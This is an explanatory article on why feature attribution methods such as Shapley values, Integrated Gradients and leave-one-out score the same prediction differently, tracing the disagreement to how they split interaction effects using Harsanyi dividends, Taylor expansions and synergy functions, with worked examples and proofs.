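# How feature attribution methods divide interaction effects: Taylor terms and Harsanyi dividends

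## Why one prediction gets several sets of feature scores

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its part in that prediction. For example, a model might use the fields of a loan application to predict the probability that the applicant will default. Data scientists use the scores to debug models and to explain the models' decisions to customers and managers.

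Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and they often score the same prediction differently. Random sampling in some methods causes part of the difference, but the scores differ even when they are computed exactly. A model's output usually depends on combinations of features as well as on individual features, and methods differ in how they divide a combination's effect among its features.

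Two closely related frameworks make these rules explicit. One writes the model as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the features. The other uses Harsanyi dividends from game theory. The dividend of a set of features is the part of the output that none of the set's smaller subsets accounts for.

### Models, baselines and masked outputs

The model f takes an input x, a list of n feature values. Attribution needs the output to be a single number, so for a classifier with many classes one has to pick a class and a scale for its output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the raw score that the model computes for a class before turning it into a probability. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability as its example. The choice of scale can change the feature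 scores.

A feature's score compares the model's output with and without that feature. Most models need a value for every feature, so one can't simply be removed. The usual fix is to replace its value with the one from a reference input, called a baseline. Common baselines, according to Sarpong and Commey, include a vector of zeros, the population average, an example from the training data and, for images, a blurred picture. None of these truly represents a missing feature. For example, a loan application full of zeros describes an applicant with no income and no debts, which is different from an applicant the bank knows nothing about.

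The masked output of a set S of features is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and all the others take their values from a baseline b. It equals the prediction f(x) when S contains every feature and the baseline output f(b) when S is empty. Every subset has a masked output, so n features give 2ⁿ of them, which is four for two features and a little over a million for twenty.

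(Some methods average over many baselines instead, or fill the gaps with values that are plausible given the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that these two procedures agree only when the features are independent of each other. A single fixed baseline is simpler, and it is enough to produce the problem.)

An attribution score is the number a method assigns to a feature for its part in the prediction. Many methods, but not all, are designed to produce scores that add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline.

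### One function, four answers

Take a model with two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ + 2x₂² + 6x₁²x₂

Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so there are 12 units to explain. If we mask one feature by setting it to its baseline value, the output is 4 with only x₁ present and 2 with only x₂ present.

Here is what four standard methods make of it. (The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is its slope: how fast the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay put.)

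| Method | How it scores a feature | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, and average the change in output at this feature's turn over all possible orders. | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | Move all features together in a straight line from baseline to input, average the gradient for this feature along the way, and multiply by the distance the feature moved. | 8 | 4 | 12 |
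| Leave-one-out | Take the full output and subtract the output with this feature alone at baseline. | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Gradient×Input | Multiply the gradient at the input by the feature's value. | 16 | 10 | 26 |

(For images, leave-one-out usually goes by the name Occlusion-1.)

Noise can't explain the differences between the four rows, because they all concern the same input, the function is known exactly, and the scores can be calculated by hand. The scores in the last two rows don't add up to 12, so they aren't a division of the output. Shapley and Integrated Gradients both divide the 12 exactly, but they still give different scores.

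Without the term 6x₁²x₂, the function is 4x₁ + 2x₂², and the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out all give (4, 2). Their disagreement on the full function therefore comes entirely from 6x₁²x₂. Gradient×Input gives (4, 4) even without that term, so it also differs from the others for a separate reason.

That term is zero when either feature is at its baseline of zero, and it adds 6 when both are present. An effect like this, which belongs to a set of two or more features, is called an interaction effect. The formula determines the output for every combination of values, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between x₁ and x₂. One could assign all of it to x₁, since the 6 disappears without x₁, but the same argument works for x₂. One could also split it equally, or give x₁ the larger share because x₁ is squared and x₂ isn't.

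Real models contain many such terms. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) gives the example of a sentiment classifier for which the words "not" and "bad" together produce a prediction that neither word would produce alone. Deng and colleagues imagine a scene classifier in which a book by itself adds 3 to the score for "study room", while a desk, a lamp and a book together add 2 more. The Shapley value gives the book 3⅔. Leave-one-out gives it 5, because removing the book removes both amounts.

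The four methods in the table all give both features positive scores and rank x₁ first, but with other coefficients they can disagree about which feature matters more. If 2x₂² is changed to 5x₂², the output is 15. The Shapley value, at (7, 8), and leave-one-out, at (10, 11), then rank x₂ first. Integrated Gradients, at (8, 7), still ranks x₁ first, and Gradient×Input gives both features 16.

### How often methods disagree in practice

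Most users look at rankings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attribution methods. Of these, 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods couldn't be compared directly, and looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

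The most recent measurement, from November 2026, concerns software that detects intrusions in network traffic. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared feature rankings on four datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Over 66 pairs of configurations per dataset, the average correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, and the overlap between the top five features was between 0.17 and 0.32.

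Those averages may partly reflect differences between models, because a "configuration" there is a method together with a model. Some of the pairs compare explanations of two different models, which may legitimately rely on different features. One comparison holds the model fixed. It applies two methods to the same neural network and dataset: SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. The correlation between the two feature rankings was −0.137, so they were, if anything, slightly opposed. This result covers only one pair of methods on one dataset, but it isn't affected by differences between models.

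In the same study, El-Mahmoud and colleagues also found close agreement between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (a method that passes scores backwards through a network layer by layer). They ran both methods on the same network and chose the baseline for both by the same rule. The correlation between the two was above 0.91 on two datasets and reached 0.97 on a third.

Krishna and colleagues kept the model fixed throughout, which makes their older figures easier to interpret. They ran six methods on four datasets, and the results vary enormously:

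- On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with just seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants.
- On a classifier of news articles, they counted how many of the top 11 words two methods placed at the same rank. For most pairs it was under a tenth.
- On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP reached a correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole regions of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, managed 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

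The rate of disagreement depends on the pair of methods, on the model, and apparently on how finely one divides the input into features. The photograph comparison changes the methods along with the features, however, so it can't separate their effects.

Agreement between methods varies from study to study. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found moderate-to-strong agreement between SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method on a small network that judges the sentiment of sentences from 116 features. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* compared the top-scoring half of a molecule's atoms under four gradient-based methods, over more than 30,000 drug-target pairs. The average overlap was 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. If overlap means the number of atoms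 that all four methods picked divided by the number that any of them picked, four halves drawn at random would score about 0.07, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but not by a lot. The paper attributes the low overlap mostly to the prediction models, which aren't yet accurate enough to yield one clear explanation.

In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

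A low correlation shows how much explanations disagree, but not why. *GRANITE* (2026), which presents a technique for finding regions of the data where explanations agree, gives two possible causes, which are differences in how the methods mask features and differences in how they handle interactions. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove that interactions between groups of features, such as patches of pixels, cause the disagreements. Without these interactions, the same explanation is best by every measure of faithfulness they consider.

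Interactions can't be the only reason scores differ, since *GRANITE* includes an example of a feature that enters the model linearly, with no interaction, and still gets different scores when the methods mask differently and the features are correlated. This example is compatible with Laberge and Ahmad's theorem if the theorem assumes a common way of masking. In the running example, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out all use the same baseline, so their scores can differ only because of the interaction.

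### Where the frameworks come from

Game theorists studied how to divide joint effects before machine learning researchers did. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed his value as an answer to what a player can reasonably expect from a game in which groups of players earn something together. According to Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, the economist John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959 and showed that dividing every group's dividend equally among its members gives the Shapley value. Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, then built a theory of bargaining in which the members of each group negotiate over its dividends. The work on Taylor expansions is much more recent. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, rewrote seven attribution methods in terms of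 a Taylor expansion of the model. Their 2023 preprint, whose journal version is *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (2024), extended this to fourteen methods and proved that the Taylor terms involving exactly a given set of features add up to that set's Harsanyi dividend. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld published their Weighted Möbius Score in May 2023, before the journal version appeared. It uses only masked outputs, not derivatives, so it applies to any model one can run, and it also covers methods that score sets of features instead of single ones. For the same reason, it doesn't cover gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, though Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest the Taylor expansion of Deng and colleagues as a possible way to connect the two approaches.

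## Harsanyi dividends: the effect that belongs to each set of features

The Harsanyi dividend of a set of features is the set's masked output minus everything its smaller subsets already account for.

### Two formulas for the dividend

Write f(x_S) for the masked output of a set S and H(S) for its dividend. The dividend of the empty set is the baseline output f(b). From there one works upwards by size:

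H(S) = f(x_S) − (the sum of H(T) over all subsets T of S other than S itself)

The Harsanyi dividend of a single feature is the masked output with only that feature present, minus the baseline output. This is the feature's independent effect. The dividend of a pair is the masked output with only those two features present, minus the baseline output and both independent effects. This is the pair's interaction effect.

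The running example has masked outputs of 0 with nothing present, 4 with x₁, 2 with x₂ and 12 with both. Its dividends are:

- H(∅) = 0
- H({1}) = 4 − 0 = 4
- H({2}) = 2 − 0 = 2
- H({1,2}) = 12 − 4 − 2 − 0 = 6

The last three are the values of the function's three terms, 4x₁, 2x₂² and 6x₁²x₂, at the input. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld find the same pattern in a general quadratic of two variables: the dividend of {1} collects the terms that contain only x₁, and the dividend of {1,2} is the term that contains both. (Reading dividends off a formula like this needs a baseline of zero. If the baseline value of x₂ were 1, the same as its actual value, masking x₂ would change nothing, and the whole 6 would move from the pair's dividend to the dividend of {1}.)

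The second formula skips the intermediate steps:

H(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(x_T)

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The set's own masked output gets a plus sign, the subsets with one feature fewer get a minus, those with two fewer get a plus, and so on. For three features:

H({1,2,3}) = f(x₁₂₃) − f(x₁₂) − f(x₁₃) − f(x₂₃) + f(x₁) + f(x₂) + f(x₃) − f(b)

where x₁₂ is short for the input with only features 1 and 2 present. The signs alternate because subtraction overshoots. Every feature belongs to two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes its independent effect twice, and one has to add it back once.

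We can check this with the scene classifier from earlier, which adds 3 for the book and 2 more when the desk, lamp and book appear together. If there are no other effects, the masked output is 5 for all three objects, 3 for any smaller set that includes the book, and 0 for the rest. The alternating sum is 5 − 3 − 3 − 0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 2, which matches the 2 added for the three objects together.

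(Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld subtract f(b) from every masked output before they begin, which makes the empty set's dividend zero. The other dividends come out the same either way.)

### Why no other numbers will do

For every set S, the dividends of S and its subsets must add up to f(x_S). This is stricter than requiring only that all the dividends add up to 12. Giving 5 to x₁, 5 to x₂ and 2 to the pair would produce the right total, but the 5 for x₁ would be wrong because the output with only x₁ present is 4.

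The dividends are the only numbers that meet this requirement. Suppose g assigns a number to each set and meets the requirement. For the empty set, the requirement is g(∅) = f(b), which fixes g(∅). For a single feature i, it is g(∅) + g({i}) = f(x_i), which then fixes g({i}). In general, once g is known for all the smaller subsets of S, the requirement for S has one unknown, g(S), and solving for it gives the recursive formula above, so g(S) is the dividend of S.

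We still have to show that the alternating sum gives the same number. We replace each f(x_T) in it with the sum of g(R) over all subsets R of T. Each g(R) then appears once for every set T that contains R and lies within S, with the sign of the f(x_T) term it came from.

- If R is S itself, there is only one such T, namely S, and its sign is plus.
- If R is smaller, then S has some features outside R, and T can be R plus any selection of them. Pick one of these outside features and call it k. Each selection without k has a partner that is identical except that it includes k. The two differ in size by one, so they have opposite signs and cancel.

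Everything cancels except g(S), which completes the proof. This result is called Möbius inversion, and it means that summing over subsets and taking the alternating sum undo each other.

There are therefore as many dividends as masked outputs, 2ⁿ for n features, and each list can be calculated from the other. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) prove this for neural networks in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* and point out that it holds whether or not the features depend on each other.

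Dividends become harder to calculate as the number of features grows. The dividend of a pair needs only four masked outputs, but that of a ten-feature set needs 1,024, and small errors can add up over that many terms. If each masked output is off by up to 0.01, the dividend of a ten-feature set could be off by as much as 10. Calculating every dividend is infeasible for raw images or detailed 3D objects. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, work with 3D objects made up of about 2,500 points each, for which the number of dividends would have 753 digits. They instead treat eight to ten labelled parts of the object as the features, which leaves at most 1,024 sets.

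### An effect that needs every member

By the requirement above, the masked output of a set R includes the dividend H(S) exactly when R contains all of S. Each dividend therefore behaves like a logical AND, because masking any one member of S removes all of H(S).

Ren and colleagues give the example of the sentence "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and that meaning disappears if any of the three words is missing. Li and Zhang use the expression "green hand", which means a beginner, and a face classifier in which eyes, nose and mouth jointly add to the score.

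The proof works for any 2ⁿ numbers, so even if random numbers replaced the masked outputs, they would still decompose into a perfect sum of ANDs. The proof therefore doesn't show that the network has learned these phrases as units. Li and Zhang themselves raise the concern that the decomposition might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaningful concept behind it.

Li and Zhang look for regularities that the mathematics doesn't guarantee. One is sparsity. They count a dividend as large if it exceeds 5% of the biggest one, and find about 20 to 80 large dividends per input, with the rest close to zero. (Ren and colleagues similarly report that 10 to 100 dividends are usually enough to approximate a network's masked outputs.) Li and Zhang also check whether the same sets matter for different inputs. On five of the 3D objects, all motorbikes, the set made up of the light, the front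 wheel and the middle of the frame always had a positive dividend, while the set made up of the handle, the front wheel and the front of the frame usually had a negative one. Finally, they test whether different networks trained for the same task rely on similar sets, and whether a given set consistently pushes the output toward the same class. They found such regularities in most of their tasks, though not in a few extreme cases, such as networks that had collapsed into simple linear models.

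This is decent evidence that the large dividends capture something stable about how those networks respond to masking. It's weaker evidence about how the networks work internally, since a dividend depends only on outputs. The figure of 20 to 80 is also less impressive given that nine parts have only 512 subsets.

### When a dividend is negative

In some models, either of two features raises the output, but having both raises it no further. For example, a spam filter might compute a logical OR, giving a message a score of 1 if it contains "free money", "act now" or both. Its dividends are 1 for each phrase and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the pair.

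| Rule | Neither present | Only the first | Only the second | Both | H({1}) | H({2}) | H({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The −1 corrects for the two independent effects counting the same point twice, which brings the total back to 1. It does not mean that the two phrases together make the message look less like spam. A negative dividend for a pair often indicates this kind of redundancy between its features.

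Saturation does the same thing more gradually. If a classifier's raw score starts at 0 and each of two features adds 2, the pair's dividend is zero because the raw score is a plain sum. The S-shaped logistic function converts this score to a probability of 0.50 at the baseline, 0.88 with either feature alone and 0.98 with both, so the pair's dividend becomes 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. This interaction comes entirely from the change of scale, since the second feature adds less than the first when the probability is already close to its ceiling of 1.

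A negative dividend can also arise when one word reverses the effect of another. If "good" alone adds 2 to a sentiment score, "not" alone adds nothing, and "not good" brings the score to −1, the pair's dividend is −3. One can distinguish this from redundancy by comparing the masked outputs. In the spam filter, both phrases together score as high as either one alone, whereas "not good" scores far below "good".

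The sign is also harder to read for larger sets. In an OR of three features, each feature has a dividend of 1, each pair −1, and the set of all three +1. All of this is redundancy, including the positive number at the end, which makes up for the pairs having subtracted too much. (One could avoid these chains of corrections by treating OR effects as building blocks in their own right. Li and Zhang note that an OR effect is mathematically a special kind of AND effect.)

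### Four properties

Ren and colleagues list several properties of the dividends, four of which matter for comparing attribution methods:

- **Efficiency:** the dividends of all non-empty sets add up to f(x) − f(b).
- **Linearity:** if one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its dividends are the sums of theirs.
- **Dummy:** if a feature changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present, every interaction effect that involves it is zero.
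- **Symmetry:** if two features are interchangeable in every masked output, then swapping one for the other in a set leaves the set's dividend the same.

All four properties follow quickly from the alternating sum. They hold for the dividends, but an attribution method that builds its scores from dividends can still break the corresponding rule for scores. Leave-one-out does so in the running example, where its scores add up to 18 although the dividends add up to 12.

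A stricter version of the dummy property covers features that never change the output. Dehez notes that a player in a game contributes nothing to any group if and only if every dividend involving that player is zero. It isn't enough for the dividends to add up to zero. In the spam filter, deleting "free money" from a message that contains both phrases changes nothing, because the phrase's dividend of 1 and the pair's dividend of −1 cancel. But the phrase still matters to the model, because deleting it after "act now" does change the output.

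### Unanimity games and bargaining

Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) starts from game theory's assumption that players can value every prospect they might face. Having to play another game is one such prospect, so it should be possible to value a game. The paper considers cooperative games in which players can transfer utility among themselves, and represents each game entirely by what every coalition (group of players) can obtain. For a set of features, the corresponding quantity is the masked output minus the baseline output.

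Shapley's building blocks were unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a coalition T, any group that includes all of T obtains 1, and every other group obtains 0. The game is a pure AND, with a dividend of 1 for T and 0 for every other coalition. As Dehez explains, Shapley showed that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and Harsanyi later interpreted the weights as dividends. This made games much easier to value. In T's unanimity game, the members of T are interchangeable and outsiders contribute nothing, so Shapley's axioms give each member an equal share of the 1. A player's value in any other game is the sum of its shares from the unanimity games, each multiplied by that coalition's dividend.

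Harsanyi interpreted the weights economically, as payments from a coalition to its members. The coalition can make these payments because its dividend and those of all its subgroups add up to exactly what it can obtain. In Harsanyi's theory of bargaining, the agreement among everyone should reflect what smaller groups would do if that agreement failed.

The 1963 theory also covers players who can't freely transfer utility to one another. In the solution, as *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) presents it, each player has a weight that puts their payoff on a common scale. Each coalition has a number, positive or negative, that each member receives, and a player's weighted payoff is the sum of these numbers over all the coalitions the player belongs to. When utility is transferable and the weights are equal, multiplying a coalition's number by its size gives the dividend H(S).

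Economists commonly assume that two separate groups in these games never lose by joining forces. Under that assumption, the dividend of a pair of players can't be negative, so an OR between two players can't occur. Negative dividends are still possible with three or more players. For example, if any two of three players can obtain 1 and the third adds nothing, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the full group has a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. Machine-learning models don't have to satisfy this assumption, so even a pair of features can have a negative dividend.

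## Taylor terms and how they relate to dividends

In the running example, the pair's dividend is 6. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 4 of the 6 and x₂ only 2, because x₁ is squared in the interaction and x₂ isn't. The dividend alone doesn't show these powers, so we use a Taylor expansion to split each dividend into terms that show the power of each variable.

### The expansion around the baseline

A Taylor series reconstructs a function from its derivatives at one point. Deng and colleagues use the baseline as that point. For a model with a single feature, the series is

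f(x) = f(b) + f′(b)(x − b) + f″(b)(x − b)²/2! + f‴(b)(x − b)³/3! + …

With several features, there is one term for every combination of powers. Each term has a degree vector κ = [κ₁, …, κₙ], which lists the power to which each feature appears in it. The Taylor term for κ is

I(κ) = D(κ) / (κ₁! κ₂! … κₙ!) × (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ (x₂ − b₂)^κ₂ … (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ

D(κ) is the derivative of f taken κ₁ times with respect to x₁, κ₂ times with respect to x₂ and so on, evaluated at the baseline b. The prediction f(x) is f(b) plus all the Taylor terms. A term's total degree is the sum of the entries in its degree vector.

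The running example, f = 4x₁ + 2x₂² + 6x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zero, has three non-zero terms:

| Degree vector | Derivative at the baseline | Taylor term | Value at (1, 1) | Features in the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 4 | 4x₁ | 4 | x₁ |
| [0, 2] | 4 | (4/2!)x₂² = 2x₂² | 2 | x₂ |
| [2, 1] | 12 | (12/2!)x₁²x₂ = 6x₁²x₂ | 6 | x₁ and x₂ |

Every other derivative is zero at the baseline, including some that aren't zero elsewhere. For example, differentiating once with respect to each feature gives 12x₁, which is 12 at the input but 0 at the baseline.

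Most models aren't polynomials, so their Taylor expansions have infinitely many terms. Even the low-degree terms can be too many to manage. For an image with 784 pixels, there are 308,504 possible terms of total degree one or two.

We then group the terms by which features they contain, ignoring the powers. The terms that contain only x₂ form one group, whose sum is the independent effect of x₂. This group includes 2x₂², since a curved response to a single feature isn't an interaction. Terms with degree vectors [1, 1], [2, 1] and [1, 5] belong to the group for {1, 2}, whose sum is the pair's interaction effect.

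### Why each group adds up to a dividend

The terms in each group add up to the Harsanyi dividend of that group's features, which connects the two frameworks. Deng and colleagues state this theorem for sets of two or more features, but their proof also covers single features.

Masking the features outside a set T doesn't change the derivatives in the Taylor series, because they are all taken at the baseline. It only sets the difference xᵢ − bᵢ to zero for each masked feature. Every term that contains a masked feature therefore vanishes, while terms made up only of features in T keep their values. So the masked output f(x_T) equals f(b) plus the group totals of all non-empty subsets of T.

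That is the requirement that defines the dividends, and by the uniqueness argument above, no other numbers meet it, so the group totals are the dividends. In the running example, masking x₂ removes the terms [0, 2] and [2, 1], which leaves an output of 4.

(Sorting an infinite sum into groups changes the order of its terms, and this can change the result. It can't if the sum still converges after one replaces every term with its absolute value. When that holds at the input, it also holds at every masked input, whose series is a selection of the same terms.)

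### Scores as weighted sums of terms

Deng and colleagues write the score of feature i as

aᵢ = Σ over κ of w(i, κ) × I(κ)

where w(i, κ) is the share of the Taylor term I(κ) that the method adds to the feature's score.

We can read the shares in the running example off the scores. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out all give 4x₁ entirely to x₁ and 2x₂² entirely to x₂. Subtracting the 4 from x₁'s scores of 7, 8 and 10 leaves 3, 4 and 6, so x₁'s share of the remaining term is 1/2, 2/3 and 1. The share of x₂ is 1/2, 1/3 and 1. (Gradient×Input needs an expansion around the input instead of the baseline.)

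The formula alone doesn't rule out any score. If at least one Taylor term is nonzero, any score can be written as a weighted sum of Taylor terms by choosing the weights afterwards. The formula becomes informative when the shares follow a rule that can be stated in advance, such as an equal share for every feature in the term.

The formula also works with dividends in place of Taylor terms. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of such rules called the Harsanyi set. In this family, the shares of each dividend are never negative, add up to one, and go only to features in the dividend's set, so the scores always add up to f(x) − f(b). The Shapley value belongs to the family, but leave-one-out doesn't, because it gives the full 6 to each feature.

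### What the dividends leave out

Consider the model x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂², with the input at (1, 1) and the baseline at (0, 0). Its output is zero at the baseline, at the input and with either feature masked. Every dividend is therefore zero, and any method that uses only these four outputs gives both features a score of zero. But Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of −1/3.

This happens because the two Taylor terms, worth 1 and −1, cancel in the dividend, but Integrated Gradients splits them in different proportions. It gives x₁ two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second, for a score of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. No formula based on dividends can produce this score, because any share of a zero dividend is zero.

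The powers disappear from the dividends because masking treats each feature as a switch that is 0 at the feature's baseline and 1 at its actual value, and squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. In terms of switches z₁ and z₂, the running example is 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 6z₁z₂. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses this form for games in general, writing each as a polynomial whose coefficients are the dividends and in which no switch has a power above one.

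This polynomial matches the model when every switch is fully on or off, but not necessarily in between. Suppose both switches move together from 0 to 1, with t as their shared position. The polynomial's slope for the first feature is 4 + 6t. Its average over this path is 7, which is the feature's Shapley value. The model's own slope is 4 + 12t², and its average is 8, which is the feature's Integrated Gradients score. The methods disagree here because Integrated Gradients depends on the model's values between the baseline and the input.

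### When the series doesn't converge

Dividends exist for any model one can run, whereas Taylor terms exist only if the model has derivatives of every order at the baseline. The Taylor terms add up to the prediction only if the series converges to it, which can fail to happen even for a very simple classifier.

The saturation example from earlier is one. The model is σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the logistic function, with the input at (2, 2) and the baseline at (0, 0). Its dividends are about 0.381 for each feature and −0.280 for the pair. If s is the raw score x₁ + x₂, the Taylor series is

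σ(s) = 1/2 + s/4 − s³/48 + s⁵/480 − …

At the input, s is 4 and the true output is 0.98. The first two terms of the series add up to 1.50, and adding the next terms one at a time gives 0.17, 2.30, −1.15 and 4.44, each further from the true output than the sum before it.

This happens because the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), breaks down at the complex number s = iπ, where its denominator is zero. A Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest such point, even if that point isn't real, so the series around zero converges only for raw scores between −π and π. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) describes the same limit for log(1 + eˢ), whose derivative is the logistic function, to help explain why large training steps can ruin a network.

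With only one feature present, the raw score is 2, which is within the limit, so the series gives the correct independent effect of 0.381. The sum of the terms that contain both features doesn't converge, even though the pair has a well-defined dividend.

Moving the baseline doesn't necessarily help. If the raw score at the baseline is δ, the series converges up to a distance of √(δ² + π²), by Sao's formula for two classes. Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from its features in this way, and the probability rises from 10% at the baseline to 90% at the input. The raw score goes from −2.2 to 2.2, a distance of 4.4, but the series converges only up to 3.8. Attribution users often want to explain such confident predictions. Explaining the raw score instead of the probability would remove the problem for this classifier, but a network with logistic units in its inner layers could still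 have it.

Deng and colleagues tested their formulas on networks with logistic units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They kept only the terms of total degree one and two and compared the resulting scores with those from the actual methods. The average error was between 0.8% and 2.7% for six methods, and zero for Gradient×Input. However, they made each baseline by adding random noise to the input. A noisy copy of an image is usually much closer to it than a black image is, and closer baselines require fewer terms. The test is therefore good evidence for the formulas at short distances, but provides little evidence about the distant baselines that people commonly use.

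### Models with kinks

Many neural networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. It has a kink at 0, so it has no derivative there. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion doesn't apply to ReLU networks. They suggest instead studying networks that use softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, to "provide insight into the rationale behind ReLU networks".

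A Taylor expansion can fail even when the baseline isn't on a kink. For example, suppose the model is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 if either feature is masked, so the model acts as a pure AND and the pair's dividend is 1. But the output is 0 everywhere near the baseline, so every derivative there is 0. Every Taylor term is therefore 0, and the series converges to 0 instead of 1.

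The softplus function log(1 + e^(βs))/β bends more sharply as β increases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, point out that smooth functions of this kind can approximate a ReLU network as precisely as one likes. This is true of the outputs, but increasing β also moves the function's singularity at iπ/β closer to the real line.

In the example, β = 50 keeps softplus within 0.014 of ReLU everywhere. The number going into the activation is −1 at the baseline and 1 at the input, a distance of 2, but the series converges only up to a distance of 1.002. It converges at the input only if β is below about 1.8. Lowering β to 1.8 reduces the pair's dividend from 1 to 0.40, so the convergent series describes a model with a much weaker interaction.

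(Some smooth activations don't have this limit. The exact form of GELU, which is common in language models, has a series that converges everywhere. But those models also contain softmax, the many-class version of the logistic function, which has the same kind of limit.)

### Synergy functions

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also offer a decomposition that doesn't need a series. The dividend H(S) is a number computed for one input. If we fix the baseline and let the input vary, the alternating sum for H(S) gives a function of the input, which they call the synergy function of S.

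In the running example, the synergy functions are 4x₁, 2x₂² and 6x₁²x₂. For the logistic unit, the pair's synergy function is σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) + 1/2, which is well defined at every input, even where the Taylor series diverges.

A synergy function is either zero everywhere or what Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a pure interaction. A pure interaction of S depends on every feature in S and on no others, and it is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. They prove that every function splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. They also show that the synergy function is the only way of assigning interactions to all sets of features that meets four conditions:

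- The interactions of all non-empty sets add up to f(x) − f(b).
- If the model never depends on some feature, every set containing that feature has an interaction of zero.
- If the output stays constant whenever the features outside S are at baseline, the interaction of S is zero.
- Adding a function for which S has no interaction leaves the interaction of S unchanged.

The proof goes from smaller sets to larger ones, like the proof for dividends, but it also shows why the features outside S can be ignored. By the last two conditions, holding those features at their baselines doesn't change the interaction of S. The second condition then leaves only S and its subsets.

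None of this requires derivatives or even a continuous model. The model only has to produce an output for every point in a box (a range of values for each feature) that contains both the input and the baseline. But the third condition assumes that a feature at its baseline value is effectively absent. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no such baseline, and that baseline-based explanations may be unsuitable for them.

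When the Taylor series converges, each synergy function is the sum of the Taylor terms that contain exactly its features, which agrees with the theorem of Deng and colleagues. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that the way a method divides each product of powers determines all of its scores, provided the method meets two conditions. It must be linear, so that its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. Its scores for a shortened Taylor series must also approach its scores for the model as more terms are added. This result is a strong reason to describe methods by their shares of Taylor terms.

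But the theorem covers fewer models than Lundstrom and Razaviyayn claim. They apply it to all analytic models, those that equal their Taylor series in some neighbourhood of each point, and they treat it as well known that the series then converges across the whole box. The logistic unit is a counterexample. It is analytic, and they list sigmoid networks among the models they have in mind, but at (2, 2) the scores that Integrated Gradients gives to its truncated Taylor series swing more and more widely as terms are added. The theorem does hold for models whose series converges throughout the box.

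For other models, one can apply a linear method directly to the synergy functions, without Taylor terms. In the logistic unit, the two features play identical roles, so Integrated Gradients splits the pair's −0.280 equally and each feature scores 0.381 − 0.140 = 0.241. Synergy functions also keep information about the model's behavior between the baseline and the input, which dividends lose. For x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂², the synergy function is the whole expression. It is zero at (1, 1) but not at most other points, and its gradients produce the scores of 1/3 and −1/3.

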